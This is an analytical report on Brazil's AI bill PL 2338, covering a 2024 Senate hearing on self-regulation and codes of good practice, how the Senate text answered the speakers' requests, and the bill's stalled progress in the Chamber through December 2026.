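On 4 September 2024 the Senate's AI committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), only two of the five invited speakers directly addressed codes or self-regulation: Christina Aires Dias, a lawyer for the national industry confederation (CNI), and Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy organisation with offices in Washington and London. The speakers had Gomes's July draft, which already contained the chapter on codes and associations.

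Senator Marcos Pontes, who had asked for the hearing, opened it by saying he feared that a detailed AI law could be obsolete minutes after it took effect, a concern Dias later took up. Pontes preferred a short text and a table that scored the probability and the impact of harm from 1 to 5. A committee of regulators, companies, scientists and civil society would revise the table periodically.

### What CNI and CIPL asked for

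Dias proposed "autorregulação regulada" (regulated self-regulation) to deal with the pace of change. The law would contain only general duties, because the right precautions depend on the type of system, its use and the size of the company, and uses sometimes change from week to week. Companies would take new problems to their regulator, the regulator would raise its own concerns, and the two would adjust the rules case by case. She wanted the bill to be more explicit about this tool and when it would apply.

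This is co-regulation by another name, and the Senate text provides only part of it. Under article 40, a regulator approves a code, which then needs periodic updates, but nothing requires the regulator to keep talking to the companies between updates. The article also names no specific cases, so any AI agent may write a code about any system, which is more permissive and vaguer than what Dias described.

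She doubted that one central authority could find the staff or money to regulate everyone, and thought that a field without a regulator should go to the agency that knew it best. The Senate text gives those fields to the ANPD. She also complained that regulated industries disliked the prospect of different bodies setting different rules for essentially the same solutions. Leaving the detail to sectoral authorities makes that more likely, since the central bank and the health regulator could approve codes that set different requirements for the same software. CNI's objections to a single authority and to differing rules are therefore hard to satisfy together.

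CIPL had published a study that year of good practice in 20 projects, sorted under headings such as risk assessment, transparency and training. Reisman wanted regulators to treat demonstrable good governance as a mitigating factor in enforcement. He said the bill should define codes of good practice well and treat them as "atos de boa vontade" (acts of goodwill). The transcript records a simultaneous translation from English, and he probably said "good faith".

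If so, the draft had most of what he was asking for, although the regulator can choose whether to give credit for good faith. He got less on definition, since the Senate text has no test for approving a code.

### The other three speakers

Courtney Lang spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association of technology companies. She wanted the committee to delete the individual rights in articles 5 and 6 and rely on the duties of developers of high-risk systems. She also argued that developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every use of them, so their duties should cover only what they can reasonably address during design and development. She didn't mention codes here, although a code would be a natural place to define "reasonably" for a particular kind of model.

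Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who teaches at the Vitória law school, thought the draft was stricter in places than the European Union's AI Act. He said it had imported European obligations without the exceptions for systems still in testing and for open-source software. His most consequential objection was to the preliminary assessment, which the July draft required both developers and deployers to carry out for every system and keep on record for five years. He argued that, since almost all software will soon contain some AI, companies would need a department just for this paperwork. He pointed out that the data protection law also sets duties for high-risk processing but lets organisations decide how to identify it.

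He had a separate objection to publishing the conclusions of algorithmic impact assessments, because they might show attackers where a system was weak.

Ronaldo Lemos, director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), had helped to create Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. He found the AI bill's process much less open than that law's. The Senate had not published the submissions to its public consultation until someone filed a freedom of information request. He also thought that the bill copied a European model built for a richer region, and that it dealt with risk while neglecting jobs and competitiveness. He compared it to a football team made up only of defenders. He made no proposal about codes, but his complaint about participation applies to them too, since the Senate text requires no public consultation before a regulator approves one.

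| Request at the hearing | Speaker | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the individual rights in articles 5 and 6 | Lang | Keeps them |
| Consult industry and others on the criteria for high risk | Lang | Requires regulators to allow participation before they add uses |
| Make the lists of risky uses exhaustive | Dias | Lets regulators add high-risk uses |
| End the duty to record an assessment of every system | Luis Fernando Prado | Makes the preliminary assessment a good practice |
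| Keep the conclusions of impact assessments private | Luis Fernando Prado | Requires publication, subject to trade secrets |
| Count codes as a sign of good faith | Reisman | Lets regulators do so when they set penalties |
| Specify where regulated self-regulation applies | Dias | Names no cases |

The industry speakers therefore lost on rights and publication. Their clearest gain was the preliminary assessment, and it came without any argument about codes or associations. A senator's amendment made the change, and it is unclear whether the hearing influenced it.

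### Who was missing

No consumer group, digital rights organisation, trade union or regulator was among the five speakers. Dias said early in her speech that she agreed with everything the others had said, which is a concern because the hearing was meant to test an idea. The committee could easily have found a dissenter. Idec, a member-funded consumer association, had sent Gomes a written contribution on his first draft in May (Idec, 2024). That draft still placed self-regulatory bodies and certifiers inside the SIA.

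Senator Chico Rodrigues, who had taken over the chair, read out nine questions that the public had sent through the Senate's website. Danielly, from the state of Rondônia, asked how the bill would make self-regulation and good practice effective enough to guarantee ethics and responsibility. Rodrigues left formal answers to the committee and invited the speakers to comment. Luis Fernando Prado and Lemos chose to comment on deepfakes, which they said Brazilian law already covered.

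Dias answered that under self-regulation the regulator would be much closer to how companies use AI, and could perhaps fight abuses better than a rigid law that does not change with the technology. Reisman added that once the law had passed, industry could work with the government to identify good practices and verify them, as he said had happened in the United States.

Closeness to companies helps a regulator that knows less than they do, as will often be the case with AI, but it is also how regulators come to adopt the industry's views. Dias's answer depends on a regulator with enough staff and independence to reject a weak code, yet she had just doubted that a central authority would have the resources. Nobody at the hearing explained what should happen to a company that signs a code and ignores it.

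### Does good practice replace binding rules?

A year earlier, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, had instead called for active responsibility from a system's conception and design onwards. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), on the original bill, warned that without this requirement the law would endorse structural discrimination and make it worse. The coalition described regulation as a way to open up responsible uses of AI, and did not see it as opposed to innovation.

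Dias took nearly the opposite view on timing. She said regulation should apply when a product enters the market, because nobody programs with a regulator sitting beside them. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because a company can't produce a high-risk system's impact assessment or its measures against bias just before launch. Duties that fall due at release therefore still affect the design, but they don't let anyone outside the company see it while it is still easy to change.

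Some critics thought the Senate gave away too much in the last weeks. A commentary in Brasil de Fato on the text that Gomes read to the committee on 28 November 2024 accused the federal government of helping to dismantle a proposal that could have made Brazil a global reference point. It contrasted this with President Lula's speech to the G20 ten days earlier, in which he called for governance that reduces the risks of AI.

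The charge against this part of the bill would be that voluntary good practice has replaced binding rules, and for the preliminary assessment that is correct. The Senate went further than CNI had asked at the hearing, where Dias said that companies should assess the doubtful cases and a list should settle the rest. Requiring an assessment only for doubtful cases, with a short record, would have met most of Luis Fernando Prado's objection about cost and kept a duty where classification is hardest.

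The charge is much weaker against codes and certificates, because neither suspends a duty. The more serious risk is that regulators without time or expertise will gradually come to rely on an industry's code to interpret open-ended duties. A better approval procedure would reduce that risk more than removing codes from the bill, because companies will write internal rules whether or not the law provides for codes.

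Industry did not treat the Senate's version as final either. The industry federation of Minas Gerais based its study on the text of 10 December 2024 and still called for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights (FIEMG, 2025).

### The Chamber starts again

When the Senate passed PL 2338, it archived the competing bills, according to the Senado Federal. These included PL 21/2020, which would have instructed regulators to recognise self-regulation institutions. The Chamber then set up a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee's work plan of 27 May 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) scheduled public hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a committee vote. The panels were meant to allow balanced debate between several points of view. The first topic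 was which regulatory model to choose, with the advantages and disadvantages of each.

The guests included government officials such as João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, who spoke on 10 September, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). Carneiro and Fernandes's *Informação Técnica* summarises a seminar the committee held in Fortaleza on 24 November, two months after the hearings were due to end.

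In an October report on the hearings, the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025) identified subjects that the Senate had not explored in depth, including digital bioethics committees and the relation between federal and state policy. The report also covers an idea more relevant to codes, a technology-neutrality clause with a "safe harbour", which would protect those who meet set conditions from liability or penalties. If following an approved code were such a condition, the code would gain the legal effect that the Senate text withholds, and companies would have a strong reason to join. But a lax regulator could then excuse a whole industry by approving a weak code, so a safe harbour would need the test, the consultation and the withdrawal procedure that the Senate text lacks.

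The other idea is to treat public and private bodies differently. Article 40 lets public and private hospitals write codes on the same terms, and separate regimes could end this equal treatment.

Data Privacy Brasil had also sent the committee its own proposals, dated September 2025. They would make the preliminary assessment compulsory again, reversing the Senate's largest concession to voluntary practice. This would also resolve the inconsistencies left by articles written for the compulsory version. Luis Fernando Prado's objection would apply again unless the Chamber limited the duty or simplified the record.

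A smaller proposal would add interoperability to the elements of a governance programme under article 40. Companies that already run such a programme under the data protection law could avoid duplicate work if the two were compatible. Interoperability would also make it easier for auditors to compare different companies' programmes.

### The government's bill on the SIA

In 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6237, which restructures the SIA. The most likely reason is that Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal executive bodies, so a system of regulators that began in a senator's bill could be challenged in court. The Senate had tried to avoid this problem by authorising the executive to establish the SIA rather than establishing it outright, but a bill from the president is safer.

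Reorganizing the ANPD and the sectoral authorities could have a large effect on codes even if the wording of articles 33 and 40 stays the same, because those articles give these bodies the power to approve codes. The same applies to accreditation under article 34. A company that wants to know who would examine its code therefore has to follow both bills, and the Chamber has to make them consistent.

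The government's bill also addresses certification for environmental purposes. A document from the lawyers' institute IAB (2026) contains what appears to be the bill's text, which would support research on certification programmes that reduce the environmental impact of AI and promote sustainable consumption of models. Such a certificate would cover energy or water use, not the governance measures that an accredited assessor checks under article 34, and buyers could easily confuse the two labels.

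### Delay, and the position in December 2026

Ribeiro hinted at his approach at a forum in Lisbon in June 2026, where he argued for a "Lei Viva" (living law), according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase fits Dias's argument that statutes become outdated. It could mean a larger role for codes or only more room for regulators to update binding rules, and these would have very different consequences for the people AI systems affect.

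Days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Ribeiro's report was still in preparation, and Motta wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). His caution had a procedural basis, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own wording. If the Chamber made the preliminary assessment compulsory, for instance, the Senate, which had just made it voluntary, could reverse the change.

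In July the vote was delayed until after the elections. By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Copyright then became the main issue in the debate. In early November a São Paulo court barred Meta from using news organisations' material without authorisation. GDA's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego*, an article from the newspaper O Globo, described the AI bill that week as ready for the full Chamber, but Ribeiro still planned to meet Gomes to align their texts. He described adding an explicit duty to pay for content at every stage of an AI system's development, including training. The government wanted to prioritise the bill for the same reason, and the leader of the União Brasil party wanted a vote before the end of the year.

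None of them mentioned codes, associations or certification. Articles 40 and 41 are therefore fairly likely to survive in close to their Senate form, including their gaps, because nobody with a vote is working on them.

Campaigners expect a worse outcome. The director of Sleeping Giants Brasil, a campaign group, accused Ribeiro in late November of hollowing out AI regulation while securing tax breaks for large technology companies. Amanda Prado (2026) reports in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that Ribeiro had argued for more flexible duties on AI, steered a data centre tax scheme through the Chamber, and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. The scheme was originally estimated to cost R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. This is decent evidence of whom he listens to, but it doesn't establish how his text will change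 any particular article.

On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). It would give CADE more power over large platforms, some of which would be obvious members of any self-regulatory association for AI. The Chamber had not yet voted on PL 2338, and Ribeiro's new text was not yet public.
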